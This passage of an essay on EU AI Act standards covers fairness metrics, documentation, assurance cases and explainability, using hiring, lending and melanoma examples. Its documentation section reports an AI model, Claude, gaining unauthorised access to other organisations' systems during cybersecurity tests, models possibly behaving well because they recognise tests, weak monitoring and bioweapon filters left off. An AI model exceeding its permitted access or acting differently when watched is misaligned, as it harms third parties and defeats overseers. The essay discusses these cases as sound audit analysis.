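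They also describe a Finnish case about automated credit decisions. The country's non-discrimination tribunal objected to the use of protected characteristics and also criticised the lender for judging one person's creditworthiness from statistics about other people. Comparing error rates between groups cannot answer the second criticism, because a system with identical error rates for every group would still judge each applicant by what others had done.

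The law narrows the disagreement about fairness without ending it. An employer who lawfully rejects everyone with a gap in their CV may still be unfair.

Some of the disagreement might also come from a mistake rather than a clash of values. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates do not track anything about fairness. If so, a system can give up equal false positive rates for calibration, which does matter, without becoming less fair. People can disagree for a long time about a question that has a right answer, so the persistence of the dispute doesn't show that it comes down to values. But a standards committee can hardly treat Long's argument as settled while other reasonable people reject it. Even if everyone accepted it, there would still be several other metrics to argue about.

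### Testing claims that presuppose values

Scientists routinely measure value-laden things such as health, unemployment and poverty. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Alexandrova calls an empirical claim a "mixed claim" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim, because a researcher has to decide what counts as well-being before testing it. "The software treats women less fairly than the recruiters did" is another.

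The philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished between judging how far something meets an ideal and endorsing that ideal. An auditor could apply this distinction by putting the definition of fairness in an "if" clause: "If fairness requires false positive rates within five percentage points of each other, this software is unfair." Someone who rejects this definition can still accept the sentence.

Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgement, since somebody still has to choose what goes after "if". Researchers could use the community's own definition, but communities disagree. They could test every definition, but there is no obvious place to stop. Or they could keep to the facts and leave values to philosophers and voters, but she rejects this because value judgements recur throughout a study, down to small decisions about method, and because scientists learn things that bear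 on those judgements. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know what happened to orphans raised in institutions.

Lending provides a similar example for fairness. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, describe simulations by Liu and colleagues in which a lender gave loans to equal shares of two groups. To do this, it had to lend to many members of the disadvantaged group who could not repay. In a substantial number of the simulations, the damage from defaults outweighed the benefit of wider access to credit. Equalising false positive rates avoided this problem. The simulations give anyone who favoured equal lending because it would help the disadvantaged group a reason to reconsider, although they don't prove that one metric is fairer.

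Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also explain why a provider cannot avoid the choice by publishing every metric. Readers of the report still have to decide whether the system is acceptable, and to do that they need to know which metrics matter most in the case at hand.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, responds to Alexandrova by defending the use of an "if" clause to state a value-laden definition. Peters argues that researchers can test a claim without endorsing the values behind it, as long as they state the definition and keep it in view. The people who choose the values can ask scientists for advice, so the choice can still draw on scientific knowledge.

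Peters seems right about testing, which is most of what an assessor does. Alexandrova's objection has more force after testing, when someone has to decide whether the product goes on sale. A journal can publish a conditional claim and leave the condition open, but whoever makes this decision has to accept the condition.

Alexandrova sees two dangers in mixed claims. Researchers may impose values that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may not notice that they are making value judgements at all. She proposes that they state their value judgements, check whether the finding holds under rival ones and, if it does not, open the choice to public deliberation. (Who should take part in the case of AI standards is the subject of a later section.)

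The check against rival values should be used more in AI. Findings about well-being often fail it. Kahneman and Deaton found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so it matters which of the two a government measures. But some comparisons pass. Suppose the retailer compares its screening software with a rival product on the same 1,000 applicants from each group. In group A, 500 applicants are suitable, and in group B, 200 are. The rival product shortlists 350 suitable and 150 unsuitable people from group A, and 80 suitable and 40 unsuitable people from group B.

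| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Current software | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 24 | 38 |
| Share of suitable applicants shortlisted | 0 | 30 |
| Share of unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 15 | 25 |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 0 | 3 |

The rival has the larger gap on every metric, so people who disagree about which metric defines fairness can still agree that the rival is less fair between these two groups. The Finnish tribunal might have objected to both products, but some comparisons hold even when people disagree about how to define fairness.

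### Contested or only underspecified?

A committee can solve the problem by defining "fair" more precisely if the word is only vague. But if people disagree about what fairness should be, each side will just see more clearly what it objects to in the new definition.

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes a class of concepts whose proper use involves endless dispute. Gallie imagined a game like skittles, with no points or judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed and another on direction. Each team's supporters call it the true champion and can give good reasons, but no general principle could settle the dispute.

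According to Gallie, a concept of this kind expresses approval of an achievement. The achievement has several parts that people can rank differently, and it can change unpredictably as circumstances change. People who use the concept know that others use it differently, and they defend their own use. Gallie added two conditions to separate such concepts from confusions in which people use one word for two things. All sides must take their use from a common model whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to carry on what was good in that model.

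Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, gives the example of two camps that disagree about what professionalism means for doctors. Both claim the physician William Osler as their ancestor. They give different weight to the parts of professionalism, but neither has its facts wrong.

Jacobs and Wallach call fairness essentially contested, and it easily meets most of Gallie's conditions. It is less obvious what common model the rival views share, as Gallie requires. Perhaps it is the long campaign against discrimination, which could inspire both an employer who ignores applicants' sex and one who considers it to close a gap between men and women. Rivalry between views of fairness has also been of some use, since the argument over COMPAS led to proofs that the popular fairness metrics conflict.

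Gallie thought that social justice, as people commonly used the term, had only two rival meanings, giving individuals what they merit and securing a decent life for everyone who cooperates. He placed it between concepts such as art, which people can describe in indefinitely many ways, and concepts with one accepted description. If fairness in AI is similar, a committee might be able to list the main positions, even though it could not choose between them on technical grounds.

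Fairness can be contested in one document and merely underspecified in another. A practical way to tell which is to explain to each side exactly what the other means and see whether they stop arguing. If one engineer uses "robust" to mean robust to changes of file format and another uses it to mean robust to spelling mistakes, they can settle the matter by running both tests. ProPublica and Northpointe each knew which fairness metric the other was using, and their dispute continued. But a buyer who writes "the software must be fair" in a contract has usually left the word undefined rather than taken a side in a dispute.

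A more precise definition of fairness can also shift a dispute to another term without resolving it. Some researchers define fairness as treating similar people similarly, but Jacobs and Wallach argue that similarity is contested too. If two applicants have the same qualifications but one spent five years at home, people can disagree about whether that gap makes them different.

Some traditions in social science require agreement on what a construct means before anyone can validate a measure of it. Others only require researchers to state which meaning they are measuring. Jacobs and Wallach prefer the second approach because so many of the things people want to measure are contested, and they do not conclude that fairness is unmeasurable.

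### Is fairness special?

The legal scholar Veale, in *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, gives reasons to doubt that fairness is the only characteristic that depends on value judgements. If it were, standards bodies could isolate it and measure the rest in the usual way. Veale went through the requirements for high-risk systems in the Commission's 2021 proposal and listed the value choices that a standards body would face. He called bias the most obviously value-laden area but warned readers not to mistake it for the core of the problem. Legislators later changed some of the wording, but most of the choices he identified remain in the Act as adopted in 2024.

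| Requirement | Value choices in the 2021 proposal, according to Veale | Wording adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Which risks count, who is at risk, how to look for them | Specifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; remaining risk must still be "acceptable" |
| Data quality (Article 10) | What the data should represent, how good the evidence for that must be | Data must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors |
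| Human oversight (Article 14) | How unsure a system must be before it warns its operator | Sets no level |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Which measures of performance to allow, how good is good enough | Still "an appropriate level" |

The changes to Article 10 made it more realistic, since the proposal had required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". But they also made it require more judgement, because "sufficiently" has no technical meaning until someone defines it. Veale also notes that developers who use school grades as data assume that grades measure achievement. The adopted article still requires providers to attend to such assumptions, but does not specify how much evidence they need.

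Accuracy most strongly challenges the view that only fairness depends on values. Veale expected the word "accuracy" to disappear from the final Act because it names one specific statistic. The word stayed, but *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission defined it more broadly in its request for standards, as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. The paper identifies four choices in any assessment of accuracy: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and what result to accept.

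Their example is an app said to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Suppose 100,000 people use such an app and 200 of them have melanoma. An app that always answers "no melanoma" would be 99.8% accurate but miss all 200 cases. A second app that finds 180 of the 200 cases but raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy users, or 4,990 people, would be only 95% accurate.

Nearly everyone would prefer the second app, which means they consider a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm, but the statistic counts both errors equally. Suppose the developer could adjust the second app to find 190 cancers, but it would then give false alarms to 15% of healthy users. Each additional cancer found would send almost 1,000 more healthy people to a dermatologist. Doctors who agreed on every number could still disagree about whether to make that change, even though the choice involves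 no comparison between groups.

Privacy raises the same difficulty. Engineers can measure how hard it is to identify a person in a dataset, but Orwat and colleagues argue that such metrics capture only anonymity and secrecy. Legal rights to privacy also protect people's freedom to develop and present themselves without feeling watched, which a perfectly anonymous dataset does not guarantee.

Acceptable risk depends most openly on values. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the Act combines two approaches that fit badly together. Fundamental rights law uses proportionality tests to protect each person's rights as much as possible, while product safety law accepts some remaining risk. Orwat and colleagues suggest treating fairness metrics that compare error rates as measures of the risk that remains after precautions. On that reading, Article 9 raises the same question about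 gaps between groups as it does about every other risk: how much is tolerable?

Fairness still differs from accuracy in degree. A user of the melanoma app does not know in advance whether she will be the missed patient or the false alarm, so she has some reason to want a sensible balance between the two errors. When a change helps group B at the expense of group A, people know whether they gain or lose. That probably makes agreement harder, but it doesn't make fairness impossible to measure.

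### What can still be measured

An assessor can establish a statement such as: "When used to shortlist last spring's 2,000 applications for shop jobs, the software had false positive rates that differed by 15 percentage points between groups A and B. The declared limit was 5 points." The statement specifies the purpose, data, metric and threshold. Assessors can confirm it even if they think the limit should be zero or that false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness.

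Each statement needs to give the purpose as well as the numbers, because a gap that favours a group in shortlisting would harm it in a fraud investigation. A trustworthiness profile can consist entirely of such statements, each with its method of evaluation. The Act's rules on technical documentation already require some of this information. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that providers must list the metrics they used to measure accuracy, explain why those metrics suit the system, and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups.

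A statement of this kind does not show that the threshold was reasonable. A provider could declare a limit of 50 points and truthfully report meeting it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore want providers to justify a metric in two steps. Providers would first explain which idea of fairness suits the setting, such as consistent procedure in a legal case or equitable access in health care, and then explain why the metric captures that idea. A critic could dispute either step separately, which is easier than disputing a number given without reasons.

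A buyer also cannot rank two products that passed tests against different declarations. If one supplier declared a limit on false positive rates and another a limit on shortlisting rates, both may have told the truth, but neither has shown that its product is more trustworthy. A standard that fixed the metric and threshold for recruitment software would solve this, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy to leave such choices largely to providers. Veale points out that leaving them to providers would also be a value choice, because a provider could then gain the presumption of conformity with a threshold it had set itself.

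## What documentation counts as evidence of trustworthiness?

When a provider declares that its system is 95% accurate, or that its error rates differ by less than five percentage points between groups, the figure comes from the provider itself. An authority that doubts the figure did not see the provider choose the data or run the tests, so it has to start from the provider's records. The AI Act requires several kinds of records for high-risk systems, and some are much stronger evidence than others.

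### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before a system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Annex IV requires the provider to describe the system's intended purpose and design, including what the developers built it to optimise and which trade-offs they accepted. The provider must also explain where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned that data. The documentation must also include test procedures, metrics, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

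Annex IV calls for information about data in the form of datasheets. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed these in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), modeled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Each dataset would come with answers to standard questions, such as why its creators collected it and which uses they advise against. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a companion for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs, preferably with separate results for different groups.

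A technical file is good evidence of what the provider claimed and when, such as the tolerance it set before testing. It is weaker evidence that the claims are true, because the provider ran the tests, wrote them up and decided what to leave out.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require providers to supply a packaged test environment, so that an outside laboratory can rerun an evaluation without rebuilding everything first. They would also have providers publish a list of untested functions and interactions. They are right to ask for this list, because an assessor reviewing test reports may not notice which tests are missing.

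The 2026 amendment to the Act simplifies documentation duties for small and some mid-sized firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). This should save those firms money, but a company with ten employees can sell screening software that rejects as many applicants as a large company's.

### What the buyer receives

The retailer does not normally see the technical file, but it gets the instructions for use that Article 13 requires. These must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the metric used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where relevant, they also cover performance for particular groups, the kind of input the system needs, and any features that help explain an output.

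The instructions establish what the provider promised, which matters if the retailer later complains. CEN's draft standard on logging repeats the Act's definition of intended purpose, which also covers promises the provider makes in sales materials and statements. If the instructions limit the software to shop jobs but the brochure recommends it for "any vacancy", the provider has described a broader purpose than the one it tested.

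ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) gives suppliers and buyers a shared vocabulary for disclosures about AI systems. *International Standards on AI*, a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), describes it as a taxonomy of "information elements" that helps people work out what they need to know about an AI system. Using it, a retailer can ask two suppliers for the same information and expect comparable answers, but can't tell from the taxonomy whether those answers are true.

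NIST began drafting a standard on documenting models and datasets in 2025 as part of its "zero drafts" project. In this project, the agency writes a first text, collects public comments and passes the result to standards bodies, which can change or ignore it.

### Logs

The technical file and the instructions describe a system before anyone uses it, and logs record what it does in use. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Under CEN's draft, an authority or provider should be able to use the logs to verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose.

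Neither of those checks shows whether the outputs were right. If the screening software logged every CV, score and version number, an auditor could confirm that the correct version had run as intended, even if it had rejected a suitable applicant.

The provider decides how much traceability its system needs, based partly on the harm that could result. If the harm is irreversible, the draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The Act's minimum is six months. An applicant who learns after a year that the software may have discriminated against her would need the longer period, but the logs may be gone if the provider did not class a lost job as irreversible harm.

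Bisconti and Galisai want standards to specify what logs should contain, including inputs, outputs, stated confidence, the model's version and any outside tools it used. For functions that affect safety, they also want logs that nobody can alter without being detected.

Even a complete log is useful only if someone finds the relevant entry. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

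Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further case of similar severity. This search was much better than the first, but Claude was checking the conduct of Claude models and could have missed problems because of a blind spot they share. The record of the fourth incident had existed for about seven months before anyone at the company noticed it.

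### Following one claim through the records

Suppose the supplier of the retailer's software claims that it is "95% accurate for the intended use". The supplier tested it on 2,000 old applications, 200 of which recruiters had judged suitable, and the software agreed with the recruiters on 1,900.

The claim depends first on the **dataset record**. An assessor would check it for where the applications came from and whether the developers had also trained the software on any of them. Suppose they had used 600 for training, and the software got all of those right. It would then have been right on 1,300 of the 1,400 applications it had never seen, or 93%. The record might also show that all the applications came from one chain in one city. "Right" here means only that the software agreed with the recruiters, who may have had the prejudices described earlier.

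The assessor would check the **test report** for the version tested and the uncertainty of the result. With 2,000 applications, chance alone could move the figure by about one percentage point either way. With only 100, the plausible range would be roughly 89% to 98%. A report on version 2.1 is also weak evidence about version 2.3 if the supplier retrained the model in between.

The **declared metric** can hide the most. The software made 100 errors and was 95% accurate. If all the errors were rejections of suitable people, it missed half of the 200 suitable applicants. Had the supplier declared the share of suitable applicants shortlisted, the figure would then have been 50%.

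Next, the **instructions** must give the buyer the test conditions. Suppose the supplier tested the software on typed English CVs for shop jobs. If the supplier leaves out any of those conditions, the retailer may use the software on scanned CVs for warehouse managers and still expect 95%. Even if the supplier states every condition, the retailer may not read them.

Finally, the **log** should show whether the software still performs well in use, but in hiring it provides only partial evidence. The retailer can calculate how many shortlisted applicants were suitable, but not how accurate the software is, because recruiters do not normally assess the applicants the software rejected.

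Any of these failures could make the claim wrong by the time a recruiter relies on it, even if the dataset team, the testers, the people who write the instructions and the retailer's recruiters all kept accurate records. A good assessor therefore checks that the documents agree with each other, for example that the version number in the test report matches the one in the log. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers supply cross-reference tables for these checks, so that the assessor can find everything without the provider's help.

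### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that divides a claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, with the reasoning written out. It explains why a test report supports a claim, whereas a cross-reference table only links the two. Engineers have long used such arguments for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, usually under the name "safety case".

For the screening software, the main claim might be that it shortlists applicants for shop jobs accurately enough for the retailer. The supplier could support it with these smaller claims:

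- The test applications resemble the ones the retailer will receive.
- The recruiters' ratings are a sound measure of suitability.
- The retailer is running the version that the supplier tested.
- The remaining errors are acceptable to the retailer.

A critic can now see which claims to challenge. The second claim would need evidence of how the recruits performed in the job, which a supplier producing an ordinary test report might never have looked for. The fourth is partly a value judgement, but the supplier has at least had to write it down.

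Bisconti and Galisai think assurance cases suit AI because engineers often cannot explain a model's inner workings well enough to prove it safe and must instead argue from tests and statistics. They want a standard template for these cases, and want providers to revise a case whenever they retrain the model or its conditions of use change.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much of this structure. It divides its case about misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims and lists limitations of the argument. One claim is that unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The report supports this claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their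 behaviour.

Anthropic rates severe misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line of evidence, so its combined claim is stronger than any single line supports. This reasoning can be sound only if the lines are reasonably independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and each of four findings is three times as likely if the flaw is absent. The chance falls to about 0.3% if the findings are independent, but only to about 8% if all four are the same observation. Models that behave well because they recognise a test could produce this overlap, and Anthropic lists this as a limitation.

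Assurance cases can also go badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, found that the people preparing the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. People who have to argue that a product is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so someone else should probably have the job of arguing that it isn't.

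### Evidence about the organisation, evidence about the system

A test report is evidence about a system's behaviour, but much of the evidence that standards require is about how the organisation works, such as who approves a release or how staff handle complaints.

EN 18286, on quality management, is of this second kind. It supports Article 17 of the Act and became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A provider that follows it must have procedures for design control, testing, data management and incident reporting, and assign responsibility for each. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the draft, that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the provider's obligations under the Act. It does not mean that the product is good, as a buyer might assume.

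ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies more freedom. A company following it keeps records such as an AI policy, risk assessments, assessments of a system's impact on people, internal audits and management reviews. It also writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it has adopted and gives its reasons for leaving out others. Two companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may therefore have quite different controls, so a buyer should ask for the statement as well as the certificate. Smith points out that a European standard supporting the Act may not let providers pick from a list of controls in this way.

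Certificates and similar documents differ in who issues them and what they cover. In the table, a notified body is an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.

| Document | Who issues it | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU declaration of conformity | The provider | The provider takes responsibility for compliance with the Act | Whether anyone else has checked |
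| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | Auditors found that a management system met the standard within a stated scope | How well any particular product works |
| Approval of a quality management system under the Act | A notified body | The provider's procedures meet Article 17 | Whether staff followed them for a given release |
| Technical documentation certificate under the Act | A notified body | The assessor examined one system's file and found that the system met the requirements | How the system behaves in conditions nobody tested |
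| Test report | A laboratory | One version achieved a result on stated data | Other versions, data and uses |

The Act lets providers of recruitment software carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the retailer may receive a declaration of conformity, and perhaps an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, even though no outsider has tested the product. Certification is also further along for organisations than for AI systems. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets rules for the bodies that audit AI management systems, while ISO/IEC 42007, on designing assessment schemes for AI systems, was still a draft open for comment in November 2026, according to OIML.

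Evidence about process can still be useful after the supplier changes the model, when a test report goes out of date. If the supplier has a reliable procedure for retesting every new version, the retailer has some reason to trust future versions. An orderly process also makes several breaks in the chain less likely, including the mismatched version numbers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything", which is too much to expect of a document about procedures.

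A procedure can exist while the system runs without it. Anthropic uses automatic filters, known as classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. If an auditor had asked during those eleven months whether the company had such filters, the truthful answer would have been yes. To find the gap, the auditor would have had to look for something missing from the logs. CEN's draft allows for this by defining an event to include an expected change that does not occur.

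### How complete is real documentation?

The duties for recruitment software and similar systems do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet study how well providers keep the files the Act requires. Researchers have instead studied what developers publish voluntarily, mostly about general-purpose models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclose particular facts about their flagship models. The average score was 40, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models after release.

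The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers replaced some indicators with harder ones and added companies that had not taken part before, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The gap between 95 and 14 is more informative because all 13 companies faced the same questions. It suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice rather than a technical necessity. But the index measures only disclosure, so a company could score 95 by openly describing a poor model.

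*What's documented in AI?* (2024), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to see which standard sections developers had filled in. About 74% of the cards had information on training, but only about 15% had a section on evaluation and 17% had one on limitations. A buyer would need the evaluation and limitations sections to check a claim like "95% accurate".

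Many of these cards describe hobby projects, so the figures probably understate the quality of commercial documentation. The most popular models were also more likely to have a card. Still, developers evidently find it easier to describe what they built than to report how well it works. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads of those models then tended to rise. The link was only moderate, but it gives developers a self-interested reason to write better cards.

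### When reviewers see more than the public

To judge whether the completed sections are candid, someone has to compare what a developer published with what it knew, because counting the empty sections does not show this. Outsiders can seldom make that comparison. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, could do so for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report because Anthropic gave it the internal version, which includes material missing from the public one. METR published its findings in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

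Their best guess was that Anthropic had correctly concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

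After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Companies can have good reasons to withhold details, since an account of how a monitor fails could help someone evade it. But the details withheld for security are most often about weaknesses, so a redacted report will tend to look better than the full one.

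Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's report, without testing the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, which counts in the company's favour. However, readers cannot learn much from the absence of critical reviews when a developer can veto them.

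An earlier review shows that a conclusion can be right even when the records do not establish it. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research in key areas. An auditor in the same position should report both its agreement with the conclusion and the gap in the records, since a provider with inadequate records may reach a wrong conclusion about its next model.

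Giving an assessor more access to evidence does not always let the public see more of it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw much more of the company's internal evidence, but Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other AI developers move faster. METR was free to say that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing from the argument, but they have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence.

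### Why imperfect records still matter

Bisconti and Galisai argue that the records they propose let people compare systems, notice when one gets worse and hold providers to their claims. They anticipate the complaint that documentation is mostly a way for companies to look responsible, and they concede that none of these records would solve AI safety.

The strongest support for this comes from cases where the records embarrassed the people who kept them. Anthropic found the fourth cybersecurity incident, which its own search had missed, because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. It also disclosed the eleven months of missing filters in its own risk report. In both cases, expecting outsiders to read the records seems to have helped before any outsider read them, though a company under less scrutiny might have behaved differently.

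Records also help authorities investigate complaints. If a rejected applicant suspects discrimination, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation that the Act requires. If the supplier's file contains a signed table of error rates by sex, they can compare it with what happened in practice. A missing table is itself a breach, and is much easier to prove than discrimination. A provider that gives authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, which is a much greater risk than a salesperson takes by claiming 95% accuracy over the phone.

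Documentation can serve as evidence only if someone asks to see it. A provider that assesses its own system has to send its technical file to an authority only on request, so many files may go unread until something goes wrong. Regulators could cheaply reduce this problem by requesting a random sample of files each year and rerunning a few of the tests. Because providers would not know whose file would be checked next, they would have a reason to keep every file ready for inspection.

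## What explainability do standards ask for, and can it be tested?

A bank that refuses someone a loan may owe them an explanation. Some standards bodies list the ability to explain decisions as a characteristic of a trustworthy system. But an explanation can be clear and convincing without being true, so a test of explainability has to check whether explanations are true as well as whether people understand them.

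Suppose a woman applies for a loan of €10,000. The bank's software estimates that she has a 17% chance of failing to repay, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. Its records show that she started her job four months ago and owes €14,000. The records are out of date, because she paid off a €9,000 car loan last month and now owes only €5,000.

### What happened, how and why

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework, separates three terms by the question each helps answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user.

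A log of the software's version, estimate and cut-off would show what happened to the loan application. A description of how the software combines debt and time in a job would show how it reached its estimate of 17%. The applicant would learn why the decision was made if the bank told her that it considers 17% too risky and that her recorded debts account for most of the estimate.

"How" and "why" are hard to separate in practice, and other bodies separate them differently or not at all. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. It notes that some people call this interpretability, and does not distinguish the two. It treats transparency, the communication of appropriate information to stakeholders, as a different property. When IEEE drafted its own standard, it instead made explainability the part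 of transparency that non-experts can access.

NIST has also changed its usage. In its *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), transparency concerned whether a system's output was enough to evaluate compliance. A buyer who wants an "explainable" product would do better to list the questions its explanations must cover.

### Real reasons and reasons that merely fit

NIST's most detailed criteria come from Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*:

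- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so any reason would satisfy it. The accuracy of an explanation is also separate from the accuracy of the decision. If a bank refuses a woman a loan because of her recorded debts and tells her so, its explanation is accurate even if its estimate of her risk is wrong.

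Phillips and colleagues illustrate knowledge limits with bird-identification software that is given a picture of an apple. The software should report that it found no bird. Similarly, the bank's software might return no score for someone whose whole credit history is in another country.

ISO/IEC set a looser condition for what counts as an explanation, which can express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification is enough to support the decision whether or not it played any part. Suppose the software had refused the woman because of her postcode, but her debts would also have been enough for a refusal. "Your debts are too high" would then be a justification but not the rationale. ISO/IEC could still call it an explanation, but it would fail NIST's test of accuracy because it isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't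 reflect what actually produced the output.

ISO/IEC also accept that an explanation for the end user can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness, because a customer can do something about her debts but not about the inner workings of a model. But an explanation limited to things customers can change could leave out the factors that would reveal discrimination, such as age or ethnic origin.

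In a draft of the specification, ISO/IEC (2025) list over-interpretation and excessive persuasion among their concerns about explanations. These warnings are useful, but they don't give an assessor a way to reject a persuasive explanation that is false.

### One refusal, three explanations

Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020) reports that when NIST published its draft principles, co-author Jonathon Phillips warned that an explanation that satisfies an engineer might not work for people with other backgrounds. This concern applies to the loan application, which has at least three audiences.

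The engineer who maintains the software wants to know whether it behaves sensibly across all applicants. A chart of thousands of past estimates might show her that debt raises the estimated risk much more for people who are new to their jobs. She can then investigate whether this pattern is real or an accident of the training data. But the chart wouldn't show her that one applicant had paid off her car.

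The **loan officer** has to decide whether to follow the estimate in this case. He needs to know which facts influenced it most and how often the software is wrong about similar people. If he sees that debt was the main factor, he can ask for a recent statement before refusing. He also needs reasons he can defend to the applicant.

The **applicant** wants to know whether the bank has its facts right, whether it treated her lawfully and what she could change. A counterfactual explanation would be useful to her because it describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the bank could tell her, "Our records show that you owe €14,000. If you owed €5,000, we would have approved the loan." She would immediately see that the €14,000 figure is wrong.

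Hall points out in *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper* that two US credit laws already require lenders to send people a kind of explanation, called an "adverse action notice", after negative credit decisions.

### Grading transparency

IEEE (2021) went further than NIST by publishing a standard, IEEE 7001, with "measurable, testable levels of transparency". Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft. It grades a system from 0 to 5 separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. In abbreviated form, the draft's levels for robots include these:

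| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
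| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

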